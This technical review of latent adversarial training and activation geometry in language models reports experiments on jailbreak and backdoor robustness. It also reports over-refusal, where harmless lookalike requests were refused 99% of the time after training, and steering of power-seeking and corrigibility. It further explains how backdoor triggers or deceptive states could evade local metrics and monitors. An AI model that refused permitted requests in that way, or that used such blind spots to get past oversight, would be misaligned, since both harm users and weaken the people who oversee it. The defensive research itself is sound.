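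The 68% is also weak evidence about the middle layers of a language model, because Casper and colleagues perturbed the output of ResNet-50's last residual block. After that block, the network only averages the vectors from 49 image positions and applies a linear classifier. If δ has L2 length ε across all 49 positions, it can shift the average by at most ε/7. The gap between the scores of classes j and k then changes by at most ε‖w_k − w_j‖/7, where w_j and w_k are the classifier's weights for the two classes. Training against δ therefore amounts to requiring the correct class to outscore the others by a margin. This requirement is sensible, but it does not test whether a ball describes nearby states well when many nonlinear layers follow.

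In the same experiment, most checkpoints from most runs of Lp adversarial training, which uses norm balls around inputs, were less robust to the 18 other attacks than the network had been before. Some runs improved robustness, and Casper and colleagues note that Kaufmann and colleagues, who designed the attacks, had found that such training can help. Training on a norm ball can therefore make a network more vulnerable to attacks outside the ball, but doesn't always.

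### Targeted perturbations in several layers

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues had not done, and gave the perturbation a more specific goal. In their targeted version, δ makes a particular harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and training teaches the model to refuse despite δ. They perturbed only the activations at the prompt's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate L2 ball for each layer. Perturbing four evenly spaced layers typically worked better than perturbing one.

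The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack figure is the average over plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, as measured with StrongREJECT.

| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The defence is strong, but it lowers the MMLU score by about 2.5 percentage points. The last column combines hidden perturbations with perturbations of the token vectors, so it does not show how much the hidden layers contribute. For Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the two separately. Perturbing the token vectors alone reduced every attack's success rate to below 5%, which left little room for improvement. Perturbing the hidden layers as well gave the best robustness on average.

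Their backdoor experiment tests the rationale for LAT more directly, because the training did not use the trigger. They trained five backdoored models to prefer harmless answers, both with perturbations (LAT) and without (ordinary training). In one model, a safety score with the trigger present rose from −7.0 to −1.3 with ordinary training and to 2.8 with LAT. LAT outperformed ordinary training on all five models, and its MMLU scores were less than one point lower. A failure that is hard to trigger from the input did seem easier to reach by perturbing hidden activations. However, they already had a rough idea of the bad behaviour, since they supplied examples of harmful text.

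### Coordinates with different scales

Despite these successes, it is still unclear whether a round ball is the right shape. Casper and colleagues point out that an Lp ball is reasonable for pixels because all pixels have similar distributions, but that each neuron may have a different one. Suppose one coordinate of an activation has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. With ε = 1, the perturbation can move the first coordinate by a tenth of a standard deviation and the second by ten standard deviations. The ball therefore excludes ordinary variation in the first coordinate and includes values of the second that the model practically never produces.

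The natural correction is to measure each coordinate in its own standard deviations, so that the allowed perturbations satisfy

√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) ≤ ε.

Measuring each coordinate of a perturbation in standard deviations turns the ball into an ellipsoid stretched along high-variance coordinates, which is the diagonal case of a Mahalanobis norm. This can change the direction of the attack. Suppose h₁ has a standard deviation of 10, h₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the next step computes the score h₁ + h₂. The worst perturbation in the round ball of radius 1 lowers both coordinates by 0.71, which is 0.07 standard deviations for h₁ and 7.1 for h₂. The worst perturbation in the ellipsoid lowers h₁ by about 10 and leaves h₂ almost unchanged. Training against the round ball therefore makes the model rely less on h₂, while training against the ellipsoid makes it rely less on h₁.

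Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, study such ellipsoids for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. They note that Lp perturbations treat all features equally, which is limiting when the data have structure. A perturbation in the ellipsoid above can change a score w·h by at most ε√(Σ σᵢ²wᵢ²), where the square root is the dual norm of w. They bound how much worse robust error can be on new data than on the training data. One term of the bound grows with ε times the largest dual norm the regulariser allows, which is a reason to use the dual norm itself as the penalty. In their simulations this penalty gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with ε.

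The theory gives a reason to match a model's regulariser to the shape of the perturbations, but it takes that shape as given, so it cannot be used to determine which ellipsoid is right. It also covers only linear models, so it does not predict how LAT behaves in the middle of a transformer.

### Why rescaling made no clear difference

Casper and colleagues tested this correction by multiplying each coordinate of the perturbation by that coordinate's standard deviation in the current batch, with a minimum so that every coordinate could still move. They found no clear difference from the unscaled ball on any of the three tasks. This result is the best evidence against the objection about scale, though it has several possible explanations.

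They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest values of any neuron in the batch, to keep them out of irrelevant parts of the space. In the example above, the limits would be around −30 and 30, so the second coordinate could still move 300 standard deviations before being clipped. Clipping therefore does not correct the round ball for the difference in scale between coordinates. But a large step along the first coordinate soon reaches the limit, so clipping restricts the ellipsoid, which may have made the two methods more alike.

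The effect of clipping must also have differed between networks. The last block of ResNet-50 ends with a ReLU, so its activations are never negative, and clipping rules out all negative values. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found values above 2,000 at the first token from layer 2 onwards. Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 4 of the chat version, and if the batch included such a token, the limits were so wide that clipping had little effect.

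Most coordinates may also have had similar variance already, in which case rescaling would affect only a few of them. Rescaling would also miss uneven variance along directions that do not line up with the coordinates, which only full whitening can correct. The minimum may have further weakened the method by treating all low-variance coordinates alike.

The comparison was also imprecise. It consisted of scatterplots of many runs with different values of ε, and results on trojans varied a lot between datasets. It can rule out a large, consistent benefit from rescaling in these tasks, but it could have missed a modest one.

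Sheshadri and colleagues tested a fully whitened ball because they considered the round ball "arguably unnatural" for activations. The task was to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. They reported that with whitening the model forgot less but also lost less general ability. On a test that put a summary of the books in the prompt, the model's knowledge score was 0.119 with whitening and 0.039 with the round ball, where lower means more forgetting.

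This experiment does not isolate the effect of whitening, because it also introduced low-rank adapters. The same unlearning method without perturbations also produced less forgetting in the new set-up, where its score on a test with excerpts from the books rose from 0.032 to 0.095. Its MMLU score fell from 45.6% to 43.2%, which made adding LAT look less harmful by comparison. The two LAT models scored almost the same on MMLU, 43.9% with the plain ball and 44.0% with whitening.

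### Activations that no text produces

A ball of any shape contains many activations that no input can cause. Casper and colleagues mention this in a footnote and regard it as an advantage, because searching beyond the reachable activations might let LAT find failures that a search over inputs would miss.

A counting argument shows how much larger the ball is than the set of activations that text can produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000ˢ texts of s tokens, or about 2 to the power 16.6s. Suppose LAT perturbs the activations of all s tokens in a model with 4,096 dimensions, so that the ball has radius ε and 4,096s dimensions. Halving the radius of a ball in n dimensions divides its volume by 2ⁿ, so we would need at least 2 to the power 4,096s texts to have a reachable state within ε/2 of every point. Almost all of the ball is therefore farther than ε/2 from any activations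 that a text of s tokens can produce.

The training can still be useful even if some points in the ball are unreachable. A model that gives the right output everywhere in the ball also gives it at the reachable points, so the only loss is wasted effort. But LAT rarely achieves this. It trains on one bad point at each step, and if that point is always unreachable, the model may use its capacity on states that never occur while a milder, reachable failure remains. This wasted effort could partly explain the drop in MMLU, though these experiments don't separate it from other causes.

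The ball can also be too small, because a jailbreak or a trigger may move an activation much farther than ε from its value on the plain request. LAT offers no guarantee outside the ball, just as an image classifier trained against perturbations within 8/255 has no guarantee against a small rotation. The results on held-out attacks show that some protection extends to inputs that training did not cover, but they don't show whether the activations for those inputs lie inside the ball.

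### Perturbations that change the meaning

A perturbation can also change an activation so much that the correct answer changes. LAT in effect steers the model with a vector chosen to make it fail. Suppose a model represents how harmful a request is along one direction, with harmful requests at 3 and harmless ones at 1. A step of length 2 can then turn the activation of a harmful request into that of a harmless one. LAT still trains the model to refuse, so the model learns to refuse harmless requests too. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in images, where they could ask people which digit they saw, but people can't check a perturbed activation by looking at it.

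A targeted perturbation is less likely to erase the harmful request, because erasing it would do little to make the model write a specific harmful answer. An untargeted perturbation only has to prevent a refusal, which it could do by turning the request into a harmless one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT damaged Llama-3's ordinary performance less than targeted LAT did, the opposite of what this difference would suggest. However, untargeted LAT was much less effective against two of the attacks.

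Refusals of harmless requests provide more direct evidence. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tested Qwen3-8B on harmless requests that look harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, and a version trained with standard targeted LAT refused 99%. We would expect this increase if the balls around harmful requests contained the activations of harmless lookalikes. But refusal training without perturbations can have the same effect, so measuring how much the ball adds would require a comparison with ε = 0.

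Merzouk and colleagues' own method applies latent adversarial training (LAT) to 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The perturbation pushes the model to agree with each statement, and training teaches it to disagree. The training data contained no harmful requests, yet attack success on Qwen3-8B fell to near zero. The model also refused 66% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They stopped training after 30 steps, when the model's general ability began to decline.

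It is less clear that the content of the statements explains the robustness. Control experiments paired the statements with opposite or shuffled answers, or used traits unrelated to safety. These versions could also reach low attack success, but with severe losses of general ability. Evidently, a model can become hard to attack because training has broadly disrupted it. The original version is better mainly because it reaches the same robustness with much less damage.

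Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, try to preserve meaning by replacing the ball. They want models to answer equally well however a user phrases a question, and they object that ordinary LAT cannot keep a perturbation from changing the question. Let J(δ) be the model's loss on the desired answer with the perturbation in place. Their method solves

max ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε,

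and then trains the model at the resulting point. The length of δ is now free, and ε limits its effect on the loss.

Part of their motivation is a link between distance and performance. They gave Llama-2-13B-chat 100 questions with ten paraphrases each and measured L2 distances between activations at layer 20. The paraphrase that produced the worst answer tended to be farther from the original question than paraphrases usually are from each other. The correlation between that distance and the drop in answer quality was 0.36, so distance only weakly predicts how much a rewording matters.

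The limit on the loss is an imperfect test of whether a perturbation preserves meaning. A perturbation could change the question and leave the probability of the answer the same. The limit also excludes paraphrases that sharply raise the loss, which are the most useful ones for training. It barely restricts the size of the perturbations, which kept growing during the search whether ε was 0.01 or 0.10, presumably along directions that hardly affect the model.

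The gains were small. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's, averaged over 100 questions. "Worst" is the lowest result among each question's phrasings.

| | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 15.39% | 0.01% | 12.62% |
| LAT with a ball | 2.04% | 14.98% | 1.38% | 12.06% |
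| Limit on the loss | 1.99% | 15.48% | 1.59% | 14.05% |

For the worst phrasing on Llama-3, the plain ball was slightly better than the new method. In a separate experiment with the same base model, the new method scored 4.98% instead of 1.99%, so differences of half a point mean little. When that experiment removed the limit on the loss, the worst-case score fell to 1.56%, which suggests that the limit helps, but the evidence that it beats a ball is weak.

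### Choosing the radius and the layer

People can check by eye how much a perturbation of 8/255 changes an image, but for activations, Casper and colleagues admit that "it is difficult to interpret the meaning of the perturbation size". Like Sheshadri and colleagues, they tried several values and looked at which gave good results.

A radius that works in one layer can fail in another. When Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with RMU to remove hazardous knowledge, they needed a smaller ε to perturb an earlier layer, because larger perturbations kept the model from unlearning at all. Casper and colleagues accounted for such differences between layers in their DeBERTa comparison by setting ε to a fixed fraction of the activations' length. Early layers worked best, and layer 3 of 24 gave the best results. For Llama-2, they used layer 4 of 32.

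Merzouk and colleagues used a radius of 6 at the token vectors and at four hidden layers of Qwen3-8B. If activation lengths differ widely across these five places, the same radius allows a much larger relative change in some than in others. They then used the same settings for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Attack success on Mistral still fell by 82% on average after eight training steps, so latent adversarial training (LAT) may work with a fairly wide range of radii.

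With a fixed radius, a model could also lower its LAT loss just by making its activations longer. LAT can adjust the weights before the perturbed layer as well as those after it, and a transformer with RMS normalisation can have longer activations and practically the same outputs. The model would look more robust inside the ball without responding differently to any text. Measuring ε in standard deviations or as a fraction of the activations' length prevents this, because both grow with the activations. This is a reason to prefer a relative radius even if rescaling individual coordinates makes no difference.

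### What training does to the representation of refusal

LAT's effects need not be spread evenly over all directions, even though the ball is round. The search follows the gradient to a damaging point instead of sampling the ball, so training concentrates on the directions to which the model responds most.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-2-7B-chat after LAT at layer 4. They computed the difference in activations for each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

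| | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Perturbations of token vectors | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| LAT at layer 4 | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to disperse the representation of refusal, but they describe the result as more concentrated. Most of the increase in concentration came from the second direction, whose share grew fourfold, while the first direction's share barely changed. The representation therefore also became less one-dimensional.

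The second direction may not represent refusal. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets and differ in topic and style as well as in whether the model should refuse. LAT could have amplified any of these differences. The study also covers only one model, with one trained version of each kind, so the change could be specific to that training run.

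## Measuring distance by data or by the model's outputs

A round ball in activation space treats all steps of the same length as equally large. Researchers can test this by moving a model's activations a fixed distance in different directions and measuring how much the output probabilities change. In tests on GPT-2 small, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, the change depended heavily on both the direction and the starting point. Some researchers therefore measure a step by its effect on the outputs, and others by whether it stays close to activations that the model produces on real text.

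### Equal steps with unequal effects

In 2024, Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's residual-stream activations with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild activations from features, and measured the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities. Gurnee also did this with random points at the same L2 distance from the original activations. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, which suggested that SAEs make systematic errors in directions that strongly affect the model's outputs.

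Random points are a weak comparison, however, because a uniformly random direction puts only about 1/768 of its squared length along any one axis, including each of the few directions in which activations vary most. SAE errors are not random in this way. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm.

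In an interim research report on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed the residual stream after the first layer, at the last of ten tokens. Moving a real activation towards another real activation changed the model's outputs over a shorter distance than moving it towards a random vector with a realistic covariance. They called the directions towards real activations "sensitive directions".

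This comparison was also flawed, as Daniel Lee (2024) explains, because its baseline directions came from subtracting the original activation. If x is the original activation and r is a random vector, a step along r − x removes some of x and adds some of r. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim used a baseline that does not involve the original activation, and the KL divergence for SAE errors no longer looked abnormally high. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

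The correction weakens the claim about SAEs but not the case against the round ball. If the better random perturbations change the outputs about as much as SAE errors do, they must also change them more than equally long perturbations in uniformly random directions. Lee and Heimersheim also found that SAE feature directions influenced the outputs more when they came from SAEs that use fewer features per activation.

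### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that the effect of changing an activation depends on the starting point. They rotated vectors in random directions while keeping their length constant. When they started from real activations, the output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which corresponds to a distance of 2·sin(20°), or about 0.68, times the activation's length. They called these flat regions activation plateaus, and found none when they started from random vectors.

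They proposed error correction as the explanation. A network that stores many concepts in superposition has to keep interference from building up, so it should ignore small stray contributions. A commenter objected that plateaus should also appear without superposition, in any model that represents features linearly and behaves correctly, because correct behaviour rarely depends on tiny variations in the input. Heimersheim and Mendel conceded that the result might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely far from its usual activations.

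Later work suggests that the plateaus are real, whatever their purpose. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) describes regions of the residual stream where a transformer's outputs stay very similar. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features don't have plateaus like those around real activations. A plausible sum of features is therefore not enough to reproduce a real activation's stability.

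*Activation Plateaus*, a 2025 follow-up, traces the effect to the network's feed-forward layers. Holding the outputs of those layers fixed removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs fixed did not. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without normalisation, so the rescaling of activations does not cause them.

The same step can be harmless from one activation and disruptive from another because of plateaus. Whitening can't account for this because it uses the same matrix at every activation.

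### The cost of a step in output probabilities

An alternative is to define the size of a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Let z be the vector of token scores and p the resulting probabilities. Suppose a step changes the scores by s and the probabilities to q. If A(z) is the logarithm of Σ exp(zᵢ), then log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z), and the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ(log pᵢ − log qᵢ) = A(z + s) − A(z) − p·s.

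For small s, we can expand A(z + s) around z. The first derivative of A is p, so the linear term cancels with −p·s. The matrix of second derivatives is F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ sᵀFs.

Now let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. A small step d in activation space changes the scores by about Jd, so

KL ≈ ½ dᵀ(JᵀFJ)d.

The matrix F is the Fisher information of the scores. JᵀFJ is a pullback metric, meaning that it measures distance between activations by the distance between the outputs they produce. sᵀFs is also the variance of the score changes with each token weighted by its probability, whereas the causal inner product weights every token equally.

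Suppose that JᵀFJ is diag(4, 0.01) at some activation. A step of length 1 then changes the model's output by ½ · 4 = 2 along the first axis, but by only ½ · 0.01 = 0.005 along the second. Along the first axis, a step of length 0.05 is enough to change the output by 0.005. The steps that change the output by the same amount therefore form an ellipse 20 times as long as it is wide.

The toy model with the tokens "yes" and "no" shows how accurate the formula is for small steps. At the activation (3, 4), the probabilities are 27% and 73%, and J is the identity matrix because the unembeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the step (0.1, −0.1), the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.0039, and the exact value is 0.0041. The step (0.1, 0.1) is equally long, but its KL divergence is zero because it raises both scores by the same amount.

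Unlike cosine similarity, this measure also doesn't depend on the model's internal coordinates. If we replace every activation h with Bh, where B is an invertible matrix, and adjust the later weights to compensate, then d becomes Bd and J becomes JB⁻¹. The product Jd stays the same, so the measured distance does too.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is a local approximation, and it can be badly wrong when a model is confident. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99.99% and a single alternative the remaining 0.01%, so that F is almost zero. If a step shifts the gap between their scores by 12 in favour of the alternative, the formula estimates a KL divergence of about 0.007. The true value is about 2.8, because the step reduces the first token's probability to about 6%. Similarly, if a model is almost certain to refuse a request, the formula could make a dangerous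 step look negligible. Plateaus cause a related problem, since derivatives at the centre of a flat region do not show where it ends.

Computing the metric also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional activations, J has about 410 million entries, which change with the activation and the prompt. Measuring the length of a single step d requires only Jd, which takes roughly one extra pass through the remaining layers. Finding the shortest path between two activations requires repeating such computations at many points along a path that changes during the search.

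Even an exact calculation covers only the outputs the researcher has chosen, usually the next token's probabilities. Oozeer and colleagues argue that researchers should measure distance by outputs because activations matter only through their effect on them. On that view, two activations that produce the same output probabilities should be at distance zero.

### Staying close to real activations

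Another approach uses the data to define distance, measuring along paths that stay close to real activations. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week evenly on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday has length 1.95 and passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day lies. The path along the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday is longer, at 2.69, but stays close to real activations.

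Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, express this preference as a metric,

G(h) = I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β),

where e^(−E(h)) is high where activations are common and low where they are rare. If αe^(−E(h)) is 1 on the circle and almost 0 elsewhere, and β is 0.01, squared lengths count about 100 times as much away from the circle. Lengths then count ten times as much, so the shortest path under this metric follows the circle. Such a path is called a geodesic.

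In practice, they fitted the curve directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth curve through them in order. Such a curve, or a surface for two-dimensional concepts, is a manifold. They fitted another curve to the output probabilities using the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. For small changes, the KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so both give the same pullback metric up to a constant factor.

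They compared three kinds of path between activations:

- Straight paths mix the starting and final activations in changing proportions.
- Manifold paths follow the curve fitted to the activations.
- Pullback paths come from a search for activations that make the outputs follow the curve fitted to the probabilities.

The researchers inserted 50 points from each straight and manifold path into the model and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. They call the deviation accumulated along a path its "energy", and lower energy means more natural outputs. For pullback paths, they used R² to measure how closely the activations followed the manifold path, where 1 is a perfect match.

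| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distance, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distance, straight | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Energy, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Energy, manifold path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| R² with the manifold path, pullback path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
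| R² with the manifold path, straight path | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On average, straight paths had 2.8 times as much energy as manifold paths. The most likely answer moved from one day to the next along a manifold path, but often jumped between non-adjacent days along a straight one. The pullback results are more striking because that search started from the outputs and still found activations close to the fitted curve, although the match was much weaker for ages.

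The pattern also held in a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along its activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The activation curve folds back on itself, so the activations for two distant car positions can lie very close together.

These results show that straight lines can be misleading for ordered concepts, but they are weaker evidence about steering in practice. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the two methods differ only at intermediate points and have the same effect at full strength. The energy score also favours paths that pass through the labelled answers in order. A model that reasonably splits its probability between Monday and Thursday for the day of an event would score poorly, because its output probabilities lie far from a curve through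 the averages for single days.

Wurgaft and colleagues say that abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy remain untested. For weekdays, the answer names the concept, and the researchers know the right order in advance. Nobody has an equally clear account of the states between refusing and complying.

### Learning the metric from outputs

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for labelled averages and a known order. They trained a small network, the encoder φ, so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. The encoder's Jacobian J_φ gives a pullback metric, J_φᵀJ_φ, that requires much less computation than one that uses the language model itself.

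With seven weekdays and an "other" category, the exact output metric assigns nonzero length to movement in at most seven independent directions out of 4,096. Movement in the remaining directions has zero length, so a shortest path could include arbitrarily large detours along them. Oozeer and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the metric, as Wurgaft and colleagues do in their definition, so that every step has positive length.

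They used the same four tasks and layer, but with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares their method with straight paths and with a curve through labelled averages, as in the earlier study.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight path | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, labelled curve | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
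| Final probability of the target, straight path | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| Final probability of the target, learned metric | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |

The learned metric reduced energy 12-fold for weekdays and 2.4-fold for months, but increased it for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the learned geometry becomes less accurate as the number of possible answers increases. They add that the straight paths and labelled curves may get low scores on the larger tasks only because they barely change the model's output.

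The labelled curve had almost the same energy as the straight line, so this study did not reproduce the 2.8-fold advantage that Wurgaft and colleagues found. For weekdays, a day of the week was the model's most likely next token at only 4% of the points on straight paths and 5% on labelled curves. Both methods hardly steered the model, so comparing them can't show which has the better geometry.

The advantage of the learned metric may not come from its geometry either. The learned method replaced the whole 4,096-dimensional activation, while the other two replaced only a 64-dimensional part of it. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The shape of the path cannot explain the higher final probabilities, because a straight path with full replacement would end at the same activation. When Oozeer and colleagues trained 22 encoders on the 64-dimensional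 version, none steered the model better than a straight line.

They also checked the encoder against the exact output metric in the weekdays case. The exact calculation took about three minutes of GPU time per path, compared with 30 seconds for the encoder, even though it only had to differentiate through about three layers of the model. The two sets of paths differed on average by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This could be because the encoder is accurate or because both searches stayed close to the same starting path. The most important missing control is a straight path with full replacement, which would help to decide between these explanations.

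### Curveball steering

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested behaviours closer to the concerns of safety research, including power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). They first tried to measure how curved activation space is. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a small latent space and reconstruct them with a decoder. They used the decoder's Jacobian to calculate the length in activation space of paths through the latent space. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path between the two latent points, measured this way, by the straight-line distance between those points.

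They take a ratio of 1 as a sign of flat geometry and higher ratios as evidence of curvature. Many ratios were well above 1, and they differed between concepts. But the numerator is in activation units and the denominator is in latent units, so a decoder that multiplies every latent point by three gives a ratio of 3 everywhere, even though activation space is flat. A spread of ratios isn't evidence of curvature either, because a linear decoder that triples one coordinate and leaves another unchanged gives ratios between 1 and 3, depending on the direction.

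A better test would divide the length of the curved path by the straight distance between the same two activations. For Monday and Thursday on the circle, this gives 2.69/1.95, or about 1.4. The published ratios therefore do not refute the linear representation hypothesis, although activation space may well be curved.

The steering method does not use this ratio. It uses kernel principal component analysis with a polynomial kernel, which in effect adds squares, cubes and products of the coordinates before looking for the main directions of variation. The method has three steps:

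1. Map the current activation to 20 of these nonlinear coordinates.
2. Add a fixed steering vector there, computed from the difference between the averages of two groups of examples.
3. Map the result back to activation space, and restore the part of the activation that the 20 coordinates could not represent.

A fixed step in the nonlinear coordinates moves each activation differently. If the only coordinate is x², for example, adding 1 to it moves x = 1 to 1.41 but x = 3 only to 3.16.

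Raval and colleagues compared this with adding a normalised difference of averages, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. In the first four rows, the score is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matches the behaviour. In the other rows, it is the increase in an automatic judge's rating out of 100.

| | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight | Phi, Curveball | Phi, straight |
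|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, straight steering did better in five, and one was a tie. The abstract's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" straight steering is too strong. The results for multiple-choice behaviours are promising, but in free text on Llama, straight steering did better on three of the four traits, by a particularly large margin for rudeness.

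The strengths of the two methods are hard to match because one adds a vector in activation space and the other adds one in the nonlinear coordinates. Straight steering had almost no effect on Phi's multiple-choice answers but a large effect on its tone, so this baseline may have needed a different strength or layer for the multiple-choice questions. The scores measure only how strongly a behaviour appeared, not how much each method damaged the quality of the answers.

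Experiments on artificial data give clearer support to the idea that curvature matters. Raval and colleagues placed two groups of points on spheres in 512 dimensions and varied the radius. Straight steps and Curveball performed about equally well on gently curved spheres, but on strongly curved ones, straight steps pushed points away from the data, while Curveball kept them up to three times closer to it. These experiments show only that Curveball works when the data have the shape it assumes.

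For Llama, Raval and colleagues also suggest a way to predict which method will work better. They measured the correlation between the length of Curveball's step and the activation's distance from its paired example. It was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball clearly won, and −0.42 for corrigibility, on which it lost. It was below 0.15 for all four traits, and Curveball lost on three of them. The check is easy to run, but eight concepts in one model are too few to establish a rule.

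Curveball also requires more computation during use. Straight steering adds one vector per token, while Curveball compares each activation with every stored training example. With 2,000 examples, this takes thousands of times as much arithmetic as adding a vector, but much less than running a model with a billion parameters.

### Dependence on the sample

A learned metric depends on the data and choices used to produce it. Oozeer and colleagues' encoder for weekdays used 1,029 prompts, but these were 21 paraphrases of each of only 49 facts. Retraining an encoder, for example on a different sample, could change the length it assigns to the same step even if the language model has not changed. An exact output metric, by contrast, need not change under a function-preserving transformation of the model.

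The sample matters most for behaviour that researchers have not yet seen. If the sample contains no examples of deception, activations during deception may lie far from the fitted manifold, and a metric based on density will assign them large distances. Suppose such an activation is at an L2 distance of 1 from the centre of the region a defence covers, and the metric multiplies lengths away from the data by 10. The activation is then at a distance of 10 under the metric, so a defence that covers distances up to 5 would exclude it, although an L2 ball of radius 1 would include it.

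Avoiding unusual activations is often sensible when steering a model, because they can make it incoherent. It can be a mistake when defending one, since jailbreaks and backdoor triggers may work by producing such activations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) therefore searches beyond the activations that ordinary text produces. A defender could include attacks in the data used to measure distance, but this protects only against similar attacks.

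### Information that does not affect the outputs yet

Metrics based on outputs have a different weakness, which is that they can miss differences that only affect later outputs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, where the first affects the next token and the second records a fact that the model will use only ten tokens later. The metric for the next token could be diag(4, 0), so two activations that differ only in the second coordinate would be at distance zero, even if they lead to opposite answers later.

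A local output metric can also miss a backdoor, even if it measures the right output. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(t − 1), where t is the strength of a trigger, and any positive result causes harmful behaviour. At t = 0.2, the derivative is zero, so a small increase in t doesn't change the unit's output. At t = 1.5, the unit is active and causes the harmful behaviour. If t stays below 1 on ordinary text, a local metric computed on that text would assign no importance to the direction along which the trigger acts.

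Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens, and by testing many prompts and larger steps. This takes more computation and still covers only the answers and prompts they test. A linear probe can sometimes detect information that has no effect on the current output, because training it requires only labels for what the activation represents. A distance that leaves out such information is therefore a poor choice for a monitor meant to detect a hidden intention before the model acts on it, even if the distance describes the model's present behaviour exactly.

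## Testing a geometric claim about a safety method

Suppose a developer trains a chat model to resist jailbreaks and then reports, "After safety training, activations on harmful text have cosine 0.05 with their old values, so the capability is gone." The example is invented, but someone who saw a low rerouting loss might make this claim. The model has 4,096 dimensions and RMS normalisation, and 0.05 is the average over 500 harmful texts at layer 20. The checks below, starting with the easiest to run, test whether this change in activations shows that the model has lost the capability.

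### Baselines and centring

The same measurement on benign text shows whether the change is specific to harmful text. If the average cosine is 0.97, training left activations on benign text mostly unchanged. If it is 0.1, training changed nearly everything, and the model may just be damaged.

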